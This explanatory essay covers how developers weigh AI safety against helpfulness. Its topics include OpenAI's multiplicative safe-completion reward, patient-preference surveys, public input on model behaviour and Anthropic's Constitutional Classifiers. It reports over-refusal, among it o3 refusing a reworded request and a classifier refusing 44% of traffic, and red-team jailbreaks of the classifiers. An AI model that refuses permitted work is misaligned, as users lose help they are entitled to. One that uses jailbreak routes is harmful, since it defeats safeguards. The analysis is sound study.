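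The study applied the model to two decisions. The first was how hot the gas entering the turbine should be. Hotter gas makes an engine more efficient, but it also wears the engine out faster or requires more expensive materials and cooling. In the model, surplus value was highest at the highest temperatures, because fuel savings outweighed the other effects. It also rose steeply at one point at the low end of the range, because a change in flight length let the airline use each aircraft more. A turbine team working to a temperature requirement would have no reason to consider the airline's schedule. The second decision was between titanium and carbon-composite fan blades, and the composite blades scored higher.

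Neither result is strong evidence about real engines. Cheung and colleagues filled gaps in the data with guesses, used a rough factor for blade maintenance costs, and checked the models only with a panel of experts. They present the results as illustrations and report no change to an actual engine.

### A price for safety, or a limit

Their paper opens with European aviation targets that include a fivefold improvement in safety. Its formula puts a price on delays, noise and emissions but has no term for accidents. Regulators handle safety separately, by setting standards that an engine must meet before it can carry passengers. In effect, the study treats safety as a fixed constraint and trades the other factors against one another.

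The case for a constraint is easiest to see in AI training, where researchers have had to choose between making safety a constraint and adding it into a single score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that if a developer adds up scores for helpfulness and safety, enough helpfulness can outweigh a lack of safety. The developer also has to justify the weights. The guide suggests giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness because harmful content is "much worse" than a mediocre answer, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be double. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a points system in which an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt loses 1.5 points and refusing a merely sensitive prompt loses 1. This treats one unsafe answer as equal to one and a half needless refusals, a ratio few people would choose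 if the unsafe answer helped someone commit a serious crime.

Developers can set a limit on harm instead of deciding how much extra helpfulness would justify it. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, both from human judgements. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises it, training then makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a threshold and the model close to its starting point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) calls harmlessness "non-negotiable" and applies a fixed penalty whenever the model exceeds the limit. But both methods apply the limit to the average over many answers, so a few very harmful answers can pass if the rest are harmless enough. Some newer methods require high statistical confidence that the limit holds, or constrain the whole distribution of harm as well as its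 average.

One reason to score harm in a formula instead of setting a limit is that a limit gives designers no credit for doing better than it requires. It also treats a narrow failure the same as a disastrous one, as with the vanes. *On the Use of Utility Theory in Engineering Design* (Abbas and Cadenbach, 2018) cites earlier research which found that product developers would not give up function, cost or time to reduce environmental harm beyond what regulations required. Some safety laws address this by requiring companies to keep reducing risk below the limit as far as is reasonably practicable.

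Utility theory also favours weighing safety against other goals over treating it as non-negotiable. One of the axioms Abbas and Cadenbach set out is that when a person ranks three outcomes from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to that person as getting the middle one for certain. If the outcomes are a successful product, no product and a fatal accident, somebody for whom safety is strictly non-negotiable would violate the axiom, because they would refuse the gamble however small the chance of an accident. Almost nobody behaves like this, since people drive to work and airlines fly despite the risk of fatal accidents. Anyone who sets a risk limit above zero is already accepting some risk in return for something else.

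Limits are still useful because an outsider can check whether a system meets a limit more easily than whether its maker assigned an honest value to a death. A developer can also combine limits with a scoring formula, as *RADE* does by capping severe errors and adding up lesser harms.

### Objections to scoring formulas

Abbas and Cadenbach reviewed how engineers use utility theory and found four common mistakes. Some of them apply to AI developers too.

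One mistake is to score things that matter only because they lead to something else. A company may care about market share and product quality only because they predict profit. The test they propose is whether the company would accept less profit for more of the attribute. If not, the attribute belongs in the profit forecast, not in the score. An AI company that minds refusals only because they drive customers away would count one loss twice if it scored both refusals and lost revenue. A related mistake is to score costs from different sources separately, such as the costs of assembling a product and taking it apart. A dollar is worth the same in either place, so the analyst should add the costs together before scoring them.

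A subtler error is to treat a probability as an attribute. Engineers often score reliability, the chance that a machine will not break down, as if it were a good in itself. Abbas and Cadenbach want them to put a value on the consequences of a breakdown and use the probability to calculate an average. The surplus-value formula does this with delays, multiplying their probability by their cost, and the threshold rule for blocking requests does it with misuse.

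An AI developer could easily get this wrong, because "share of attacks that succeed" is a probability that would fit naturally into the MIT interview as an attribute with its own curve. If the curve bends, cutting the success rate from 2% to 1% might earn more or less credit than cutting it from 10% to 9%, although both cuts prevent the same number of successes at the same volume of attacks. A straight line avoids the problem by making the score proportional to the expected number of successes. There can be good reasons for a bend, for instance if the attacks that still work at 1% are the most dangerous, but the developer should then model that danger directly.

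The last mistake is to assume that scores for separate attributes should be added or multiplied. Both methods require that a person's attitude to gambles on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. Abbas and Cadenbach give the example of an electrical device whose only value is the power it produces, which equals the square of the current times the resistance. A current of 2 amps through 1 ohm produces 4 watts, as does 1 amp through 4 ohms, so the two combinations should score the same. They generally won't if an interviewer asks about current and resistance separately and multiplies the answers. In a second example, a risk-averse machining company would have to be indifferent between $615 and $515 for the usual formula to hold as the life of its cutting tool changed.

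They propose calculating value from how the system works, as the engine study does, and asking about attitudes to risk only once, for the total. This is a fair criticism of the MIT formula, but it made little difference to X-TOS, where no known equation turned years of air-density data into scientific value, so someone had to ask the scientist.

AI developers are often in the same position, and a formula derived from a bad model of value is no better than one based on a bad interview. Moore tested how much errors in the formula matter by varying it for a pressure vessel and a model rocket. The changes could considerably alter which design was best, and Moore could predict the direction of the shift only some of the time. When the right formula was uncertain, choosing the design with the highest average value across the possible formulas produced better performance than choosing a design whose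 value hardly varied. That is sensible advice for a model rocket, but if one of the possible formulas implies that a design could kill thousands of people, a developer might reasonably accept a lower average to rule that design out.

People also disagree about expressing value in money. Cheung and colleagues argue that dollars let executives and engineers discuss the same number, and that a company can then manage the risk of a new technology with the tools it already uses for financial risk. They hope the method will make decisions objective, meaning based entirely on facts and analysis. But the tax on noise and emissions is a policy choice. If a government sets it at zero, the formula leaves out the harm to people living under the flight path unless their complaints reduce revenue. Abbas and Cadenbach accept this for a company that exists to maximise profit, whereas a charity that protects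 the environment would value the environment directly. Their test, which is also useful for an AI developer, is whether the organisation would give up profit to prevent a harm that nobody could ever trace back to it. If a developer would, a formula based on its profits leaves out something it cares about.

### The reward behind GPT-5

When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a formula called the reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward is an objective function, and the model learns to trade one goal against another at the rates the formula sets. OpenAI published the reward it used for safety training in GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

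OpenAI had trained its earlier model o3 to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how fragile this approach was. They asked o3 how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, first in neutral technical language and then in slightly more suspicious words. The model answered the first version in full and refused the second, even though both requested the same information.

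Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead of the request. It starts by showing the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One scoring model rates how well the answer complies with OpenAI's safety policy, from s = 0 for a severe or definite violation to s = 1 for full compliance, with borderline cases in between. Another rates helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by serving the user's underlying needs in another way, such as a clear refusal with useful alternatives. The reward is the product,

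r = h × s.

The exchange rate follows from asking which small changes leave r the same. If safety rises by Δs and helpfulness falls by Δh, the product stays constant when s × Δh = h × Δs, so the loss of helpfulness that a gain in safety can offset is

Δh = (h / s) × Δs.

For an answer with h = 0.8 and s = 0.9, a gain of 0.01 in safety makes up for a loss of about 0.009 in helpfulness. At h = 0.8 and s = 0.3, the same gain makes up for about 0.027. At h = 0.2 and s = 0.9, it makes up for only about 0.002. The formula therefore gives the most weight to extra safety, relative to helpfulness, when an answer is helpful but quite unsafe, which seems sensible.

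The reward multiplies helpfulness (h) by safety (s), so a more helpful answer can make up for a lower safety score unless s = 0. Suppose a model can give a full answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) or a fully compliant but less useful one (h = 0.6, s = 1). The first earns 0.7 and the second 0.6, so training favours the violation. Safety therefore acts as a constraint only at s = 0, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being helpful within safety constraints, and OpenAI's shorter public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, also uses the word "constraint". The chatbot control system described in *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026) also multiplies quality by safety, but it adds an actual constraint by giving no reward to an answer that breaks a critical safety condition.

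The zero at s = 0 also deters severe violations less than it seems to. Training maximises the average reward, and a severe violation can lower the reward by at most 1, the same as losing one perfectly helpful answer. If a full answer would be severely unsafe in 30% of attempts and perfect in the other 70%, it earns 0.7 on average, which still beats the compliant answer's 0.6. Unless the model can learn to tell its bad attempts from its good ones, it should switch to the compliant answer only when the chance of a severe violation passes 40%. At the 99-to-1 exchange rate in the earlier example, the threshold was 1%. The formula also gives zero to any answer with h = 0, even a perfectly safe one, so a completely useless refusal gets the same score as a dangerous answer. OpenAI avoids this in practice by giving credit for good refusals, so much depends on how generously the scoring model rates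 them.

These rates also lack the fixed meaning of dollars per kilogram, because their effect depends on how answers are scored. If OpenAI changed its scoring model to give a borderline answer 0.5 instead of 0.9, the trained model would behave differently even though the formula stayed the same. Changes to the written policy affect the scores too. OpenAI had revised its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information about wrongdoing, as long as the answer did not make the wrongdoing materially easier. Much of the judgement about trade-offs is in the policy and the scoring models, and the paper describes the scoring only in outline.

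### Refusal training against safe completion

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models in the style of OpenAI's o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They also compared two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differed in many ways besides their safety training.

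They tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two-thirds of them about illicit activity, and collected four answers to each. A separate AI model classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use, meaning the information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It also marked each answer as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

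In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Safety stayed about the same on benign and malicious prompts, although the training did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than a point in the controlled comparison. On the rating scale, a bare refusal scores 1, an answer that offers safety information scores 2 and one with useful alternatives scores 3. The training reward gave credit for such help, so the gain mostly confirms that the model learned to refuse more constructively. The small gains on benign and dual-use prompts are more relevant to legitimate users. The helpfulness ratings cover only safe answers, so the set of answers rated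 differs slightly between models.

The clearest improvement was that mistakes became less severe. One test used 620 biology prompts, including some that could contribute to serious harm and some that only looked dangerous. An AI model graded 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as capable of causing moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high). In the controlled comparison on the same prompts, the safe-completion model was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness.

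OpenAI also asked people to compare models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy or know which model had written each answer.

| Measure | Refusal-trained model | Safe-completion model | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

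The share of answers that human reviewers rated clearly unsafe, the lowest of four ratings, fell by a third in the controlled comparison and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also said the safe-completion models struck a better balance between helping and avoiding harm. These results support the claim that the new method improved on the old one, and they don't depend on an AI grader that shares OpenAI's policy. Reviewers still rated about one in ten answers from the better models unsafe, on prompts chosen because they were risky.

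### Why multiply?

The experiments compare two whole training methods, which differ in their example answers as well as their reward. Yuan and colleagues tested no other way of combining the two scores. They justify the product in one paragraph, headed "Intuition", where they say that only an answer that is both helpful and safe can earn a high reward, and that truly unsafe content earns nothing. Many other formulas share those properties. One is h × s², which would make safety worth exactly twice as much helpfulness at every point as under the product. Another is a rule that rewards helpfulness only above a minimum level of safety, which would make the word "constraint" accurate. *SafeCtrl-RL* at least states a weight, 0.6, for the trade-off between quality and safety, whereas OpenAI's formula implicitly gives both scores equal weight.

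The product does have an advantage over a weighted sum, because it stops an extremely helpful answer from earning a good score with no safety at all. In the terms of the MIT formula, it is an extreme case where excellence on one attribute is worth nothing if the other is at its worst. That suits bomb-making instructions better than it suits a bare refusal. A developer who didn't want useless and dangerous answers to score the same could add a small reward for safety alone. The paper reports no comparison, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considered such a change or whether it would have made GPT-5 safer.

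OpenAI has since added to its safety training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests, including tests of deception and harmful advice, than a comparable model without the added training. The researchers present this training as an addition and do not discuss how to combine helpfulness with safety.

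OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still uses the rate of safe completions as its main measure of how the model, released in September 2026, handles difficult requests. It also reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a change that bears more directly on the exchange rate. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The overview gives no formula, so OpenAI may have kept the old one and scored safety more strictly for those users, or it may have adopted a new one. Either way, an answer that is acceptable for other users can now be too risky for a flagged user.

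## Asking the people affected: a weight-loss device and public input on AI behaviour

OpenAI's own researchers set the exchange rate in GPT-5's training reward. A developer could instead ask the people affected, as medical regulators have some experience of doing. In January 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an implant for obesity after considering, among other evidence, a survey of how much risk patients would accept to lose weight. RTI International, a research organisation that ran the survey with the FDA, says this was the first time a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device.

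### Turning choices into an exchange rate

Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015) surveyed 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, for *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making*. They used a discrete-choice experiment, in which respondents repeatedly choose between imaginary products. For example, one weight-loss device might remove more weight while another carries a lower risk of death. The devices' effectiveness, safety and other attributes change from question to question. Respondents don't have to name an acceptable risk of death, or search for a point of indifference as the scientist in MIT's lottery interview did.

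The exchange rate comes from a statistical model of the choices. In its simplest form, the model gives each device a score V, which is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight. The probability that a respondent chooses device A over device B is

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B))).

The analyst looks for the weights that best fit everyone's choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each percentage point of weight loss adds 0.1 to the score and each death per 1,000 patients subtracts 0.5. A device that removes 15% of body weight and kills 2 patients in 1,000 scores 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5. A device that removes 5% and kills nobody also scores 0.5, so respondents should split evenly between them. On average, then, respondents would accept a 2 in 1,000 risk of death for ten more percentage points of weight loss. If the riskier device removed 20% instead, its score would rise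 to 1.0 and about 62% of respondents would choose it.

Ho and colleagues built a tool that uses the fitted model to estimate the least weight loss a patient would accept given a device's risks, or the highest risk of death the patient would tolerate for a given weight loss. In their published example, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death (about 1 in 10,000) to lose about 10% of their body weight for five years.

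The example describes a risk-tolerant patient because patients differ in how much risk they will accept, and the FDA did not want to hold every device to the average patient's standard. Patients who think an approved device is too risky can decline it, but rejecting the device takes the choice away from those who would accept the risk. At the time of publication, the FDA's device centre was using the tool to set the minimum effectiveness it would expect of new weight-loss devices.

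### From the survey to an approval

The implant, called the Maestro Rechargeable System, sends electrical pulses to the vagus nerve to make patients feel full sooner. The FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, describes a trial that randomly assigned 162 people to the working device and 77 to a sham one. Both groups received counselling on diet and exercise.

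The trial missed its main targets for effectiveness. After a year, the treated group had lost 24.4% of its excess weight (the weight above a BMI of 25), and the sham group had lost 15.9%. The difference was 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 13.9), and the manufacturer had set out to show at least 10. The manufacturer had also wanted at least 55% of treated patients to lose a fifth of their excess weight and 45% to lose a quarter, but 52.5% and 38.3% did. The device met its safety target. Serious adverse events related to the implant, its surgery or the therapy affected 3.7% of treated patients, against a limit of 15%, and nobody died.

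A panel of outside advisers concluded that the device's benefits outweighed its risks for the intended patients, and found evidence of lasting weight loss in the 18-month results. According to Drug Discovery and Development, a trade publication, the FDA considered the trial, the panel's advice and the survey, which showed that some patients would accept the risks of such an implant for the weight loss it was likely to provide. The survey was therefore one of three inputs, and RTI had an interest in stressing its importance.

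The survey's published example gives weight loss as a percentage of total body weight, while the trial reports it as a percentage of excess weight. At the participants' average BMI of 40.9, excess weight is about 39% of the total, so the treated group lost roughly 9.5% of its body weight, close to the 10% in the example. But the sham group lost about 6%, so the device itself accounts for only about 3%. A patient who could lose 6% through counselling should weigh the surgical risk against the extra 3%, and the survey supports the device less strongly when the benefit is that small.

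The example also assumes five years of weight loss, but the trial's evidence covered only 18 months. By then, only 72% of the treated group and 55% of the sham group remained in the trial. The trial was also too small to establish a risk of death as low as 0.01%. None of the 157 people who received the working implant died, but the true risk could still have been almost 2%. The FDA learned from the survey which risks some patients would accept, but it needed other evidence to determine whether the device's risks were that low.

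The method has since become an established part of device regulation. FDA guidance on patient preference information explains when the agency may consider such evidence and what makes a good study, using the weight-loss survey as an example. Manufacturers can choose whether to submit this evidence. Researchers still design studies for this purpose. *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss* (Wilson, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a discrete-choice experiment to study how people weigh the benefits and risks of different ways of attaching an artificial leg.

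### What AI developers have asked the public

AI developers have consulted more people than the FDA did, but asked them different questions. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, except that the researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. After removing duplicates and unusable entries, the researchers had 275 statements and 38,252 votes.

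Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which is the estimated probability of agreement in one group multiplied by that in the other. They set the cut-off at 0.723 to get as many distinct ideas as in Anthropic's existing constitution. To pass, a statement needed about 85% support in each group, or more in one to make up for less in the other. A statement with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would have scored 0.57 and failed, even though most people in both groups agreed with it.

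This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it is a poor way to find out how much of one value people would give up for another. Nearly everyone can agree that an AI should be honest, helpful and harmless. Statements about which of these should take priority when they conflict are more likely to divide people, so the method is more likely to drop them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left conflicts between them "up to the model".

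The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's. The constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version emphasised impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested and was about equally good at language and mathematics. People who used both models noticed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer. Public input can change when a model refuses, but nobody had asked the participants how often they wanted a model to refuse.

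OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, all without reading the Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules, so the 80% may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

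Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, describes one change that OpenAI adopted, which clarified that the Spec allows political content on any subject if it is written for a broad audience. Many participants wanted the model to tailor political content to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. Someone ranking a single answer has no reason to think about what happens when a model gives millions of similar answers. OpenAI acknowledges this in its list of limitations, noting that participants judged behaviour "without weighing tradeoffs between principles".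 It did not ask participants to approve the final changes.

The participants had also rated criteria for a good answer, such as citing evidence or avoiding moral commentary, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts. Unlike a ranking, the ratings record how much people care. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, add up the results for the criteria the answer meets, and divide by the highest possible total. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 before the division. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10, and that no other participant saw, also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring of two answers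 a little over 60% of the time.

For its first Public Record, Anthropic (2026) has since commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, including people who never use AI. The survey covered their hopes, fears and views on regulation. Respondents also chose the three actions they thought most likely to make AI benefit humanity; 44% included putting safety ahead of growth and 27% included slowing development for safety. Neither figure measures how much growth people would give up, or how much delay they would accept, for a given gain in safety. Anthropic published the results without announcing any change to Claude.

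| Exercise | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Propose principles and vote on them | A research model |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank four answers to each prompt | Changes to the Model Spec |
| CoVal | The same people | Rate criteria from −10 to +10 | A public dataset |
| Anthropic Public Record | 51,993 Americans | Answer questions on hopes, fears and regulation | Published findings |

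Participants in these exercises were not asked how many wrongful refusals they would accept to prevent one harm. CoVal comes closest, since a criterion rated 8 counts twice as much in its scores as one rated 4 by the same number of people. But these ratings compare features of a single answer, and the choice of a deployment point also depends on how often each kind of error happens across millions of requests.

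In *Inviting hard questions* (July 2026), Anthropic asked the public to submit questions about AI and promised to report what it does in response. It has also talked with philosophers, clergy, lawyers and others, and hopes these conversations might inform Claude's constitution. Such conversations can bring up considerations that no survey would have listed, as can expert advice like that OpenAI sought from clinicians about users in distress. They do not produce a number that an outsider could compare with a developer's chosen setting.

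### What a survey on refusals could ask

In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents could choose between the two invented safeguard settings, A and B. Per billion requests, setting A blocks 500,000 harmless requests and lets 1,000 harmful ones through, while setting B blocks 5 million harmless requests and lets 100 harmful ones through. By varying these numbers, researchers could estimate the exchange rate at which respondents switch from one setting to the other.

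However, the survey's wording could change the answers. B sounds slightly better than A if respondents read that it catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 90%, but ten times better if they read that it lets 100 through instead of 1,000. Similarly, 5 million wrongful refusals sound like a serious failure, but they are only 0.5% of all requests. All these descriptions are accurate, so a developer could choose among them to get the answer it wanted.

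Researchers can give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups and publish the results of each. If the exchange rate varies tenfold with the wording, a developer should not rely on any single figure. Researchers can also check one method against another, though Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) note in *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting* that direct comparisons are scarce. Their study asked 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors using both a discrete-choice experiment and swing-weighting, which asks how much it would matter to move each attribute from its worst level to its best. Half the participants did the discrete-choice experiment first and half did the swing-weighting first, so that the researchers could check whether the order affected the results.

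Respondents also need to know what happens when a model answers a harmful request it should have refused. Some people do nothing with the answer, and others could have found the information elsewhere. The FDA's respondents considered deaths and weight loss, which doctors can measure. An AI developer rarely knows how many fraudulent letters lead to a theft, so it would have to ask respondents about the theft and separately estimate how often a letter leads to one. The exchange rate between wrongful refusals and harms will also depend on the kind of harm. People can reasonably compare a wrongful refusal with a stolen bank card, but a cap on the risk is probably more suitable for a tiny chance of an epidemic.

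### People who never use the product

In the weight-loss survey, the patient who risks dying is also the one who loses weight. With AI, the risk and the benefit often fall on different people. A chemistry student loses out when a model wrongly refuses to help, while a stranger may be harmed if the same model helps someone make a poison.

If a survey asks people only about their own interests, someone who never uses AI would accept any number of refusals, since refusals wouldn't affect them. A heavy user who sees little danger of becoming a victim might accept almost none. Both would answer honestly, and the average exchange rate would depend mostly on how many of each kind the researchers had recruited.

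The Public Record shows that the 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than others about every harm on the list, and less inclined to slow or stop development. Anthropic suggests this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. A developer that surveys only its customers will hear from people who worry less than the public does. The gap was small on regulation, where 74% of these users and 71% of all respondents favoured government involvement.

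The FDA's decision was also easier because the implant's surgical risks fall only on the patient, so the agency could approve it for those willing to accept them. An AI developer can offer risk-tolerant users a more permissive model, but possible victims of misuse cannot opt out of the consequences. The survey therefore has to include non-users, and its questions should distinguish what people want for themselves from what they think is right for everyone. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) that the paired comparisons developers usually collect cannot separate the two.

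One way to bring them together is to ask each respondent to imagine being a randomly chosen member of the public, with a high chance of having a harmless request refused at some point and a tiny chance of becoming a victim. The respondent then has to weigh both outcomes. This thought experiment is demanding, and some people would refuse to do it, as some did in MIT's lottery interviews.

### When groups disagree

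Even a perfectly designed survey will find disagreement. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 English-speaking participants in 75 countries wrote when an earlier study asked them how an AI should behave. About 11% mentioned guardrails or similar limits. Of these, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed views. Opponents complained of censorship, while some of those with mixed views objected to specific mistakes, such as a system flagging their own fiction, or wanted a warning they could override. The participants were online workers, and because the question was open-ended, the other 89% may have had opinions about limits that they didn't think to include. A second coder, who independently classified a tenth of the answers, agreed only moderately with the first. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but an average would clearly have hidden a real dispute.

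MIT's researchers cited Arrow's theorem as an argument against merging people's preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of merging people's rankings can meet three conditions for every possible set of rankings. First, if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking must do the same. Second, the collective order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no one person's preferences may always decide the result.

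Majority voting, for instance, can go round in circles. Suppose three equally large groups rank three plans for a new model:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | Release with light safeguards | Release with strict safeguards | Delay |
| Cautious users | Release with strict safeguards | Delay | Release with light safeguards |
| Professionals | Delay | Release with light safeguards | Release with strict safeguards |

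The professionals would like to wait for more accurate safeguards, and would have no use for a model that refuses too much. Two of the three groups prefer light safeguards to strict ones, two prefer strict safeguards to a delay, and two prefer a delay to light safeguards. Whichever plan wins, a majority would rather have a different one. If a developer puts the plans to a vote two at a time, it can determine the winner by choosing the order of the votes.

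Averaging people's rankings avoids circles but breaks Arrow's second condition. Hitzig and colleagues used this method to combine participants' rankings of the answers. Suppose three people prefer answer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins. The researchers then add answer C. The three people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. The average position of A is now 1.8 and that of B is 1.6, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The choice of answers to show people can therefore affect which one appears most popular.

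Arrow's theorem is less of an obstacle when the options lie along a single line. If a developer is choosing only a classifier's threshold, most people will have a favourite level and like other levels less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences follow this pattern, the middle person's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. If the developer also has to decide on access, price and release date, the options no longer lie along a single line, and the problem can return.

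The theorem applies only to rankings, so another way around it is to ask how strongly people feel. Exchange rates from discrete-choice experiments capture this, as do CoVal's ratings. But adding up ratings assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which is the assumption MIT's researchers declined to make about utilities. Exchange rates at least share a unit, the number of wrongful refusals per prevented harm. Even so, a refusal is worse for some people than for others, and an average would depend on whose answers counted and how much.

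Publishing each group's results separately avoids hiding that decision. Merging them can drop criteria that participants supported, as CoVal shows. In one of its prompts, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants gave positive ratings both to stating a clear moral objection and to keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria for each prompt and a short version limited to compatible ones. The short version for this prompt includes neither criterion. They warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

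### Using the answers to narrow the choice

A developer may not need to combine the groups' answers. Settings A and B break even at an exchange rate of 5,000. If the estimates for users, non-users and past victims of fraud ranged from 6,000 to 50,000, every group would favour B, and the developer could choose it without deciding whose opinion matters most. If they ranged from 1,000 to 20,000, the survey would not settle the choice, but the developer could see which groups lose under each setting.

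Someone then has to choose and give reasons. In the Maestro case, the FDA did this. It did not make or sell the device, and it could set the survey aside. An AI company that surveys the public usually commissions the questions, interprets the answers and profits from the product. In the Public Record, 15% of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% for independent experts. A developer could have outside researchers design the survey and publish the results before it picks a setting, and could name the person who makes the final decision. Outsiders could then at least ask that person why they chose A if most groups' answers favoured B.

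## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: four measured options and one choice

An outsider can ask why a developer chose one setting over another only if the developer has published measurements of both. In January 2026, Anthropic published such measurements for the classifiers that stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four versions of this safeguard on the computation they need, their resistance to attack and their refusals, and name the one they think best. This tradespace is far smaller than the 50,488 designs of X-TOS, but it contains real systems.

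The classifiers are named after a constitution, Anthropic's term for a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model turns the list into example conversations, and the classifiers learn from those. Sharma, Tong and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that their prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking it, by the researchers' estimate, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions.

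Few customers would keep an assistant that refuses almost half of their requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more permissive version that covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. However, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public challenge on chemical weapons in which one team found a universal jailbreak.

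### A cheap check in front of an expensive one

The four systems compared in 2026 differ in what each classifier reads and how often the most compute-intensive one runs. The oldest, which Cunningham and colleagues call the last generation, has one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The second system replaces both with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This system is harder to fool, but it runs a larger classifier over every answer and uses 50% more compute.

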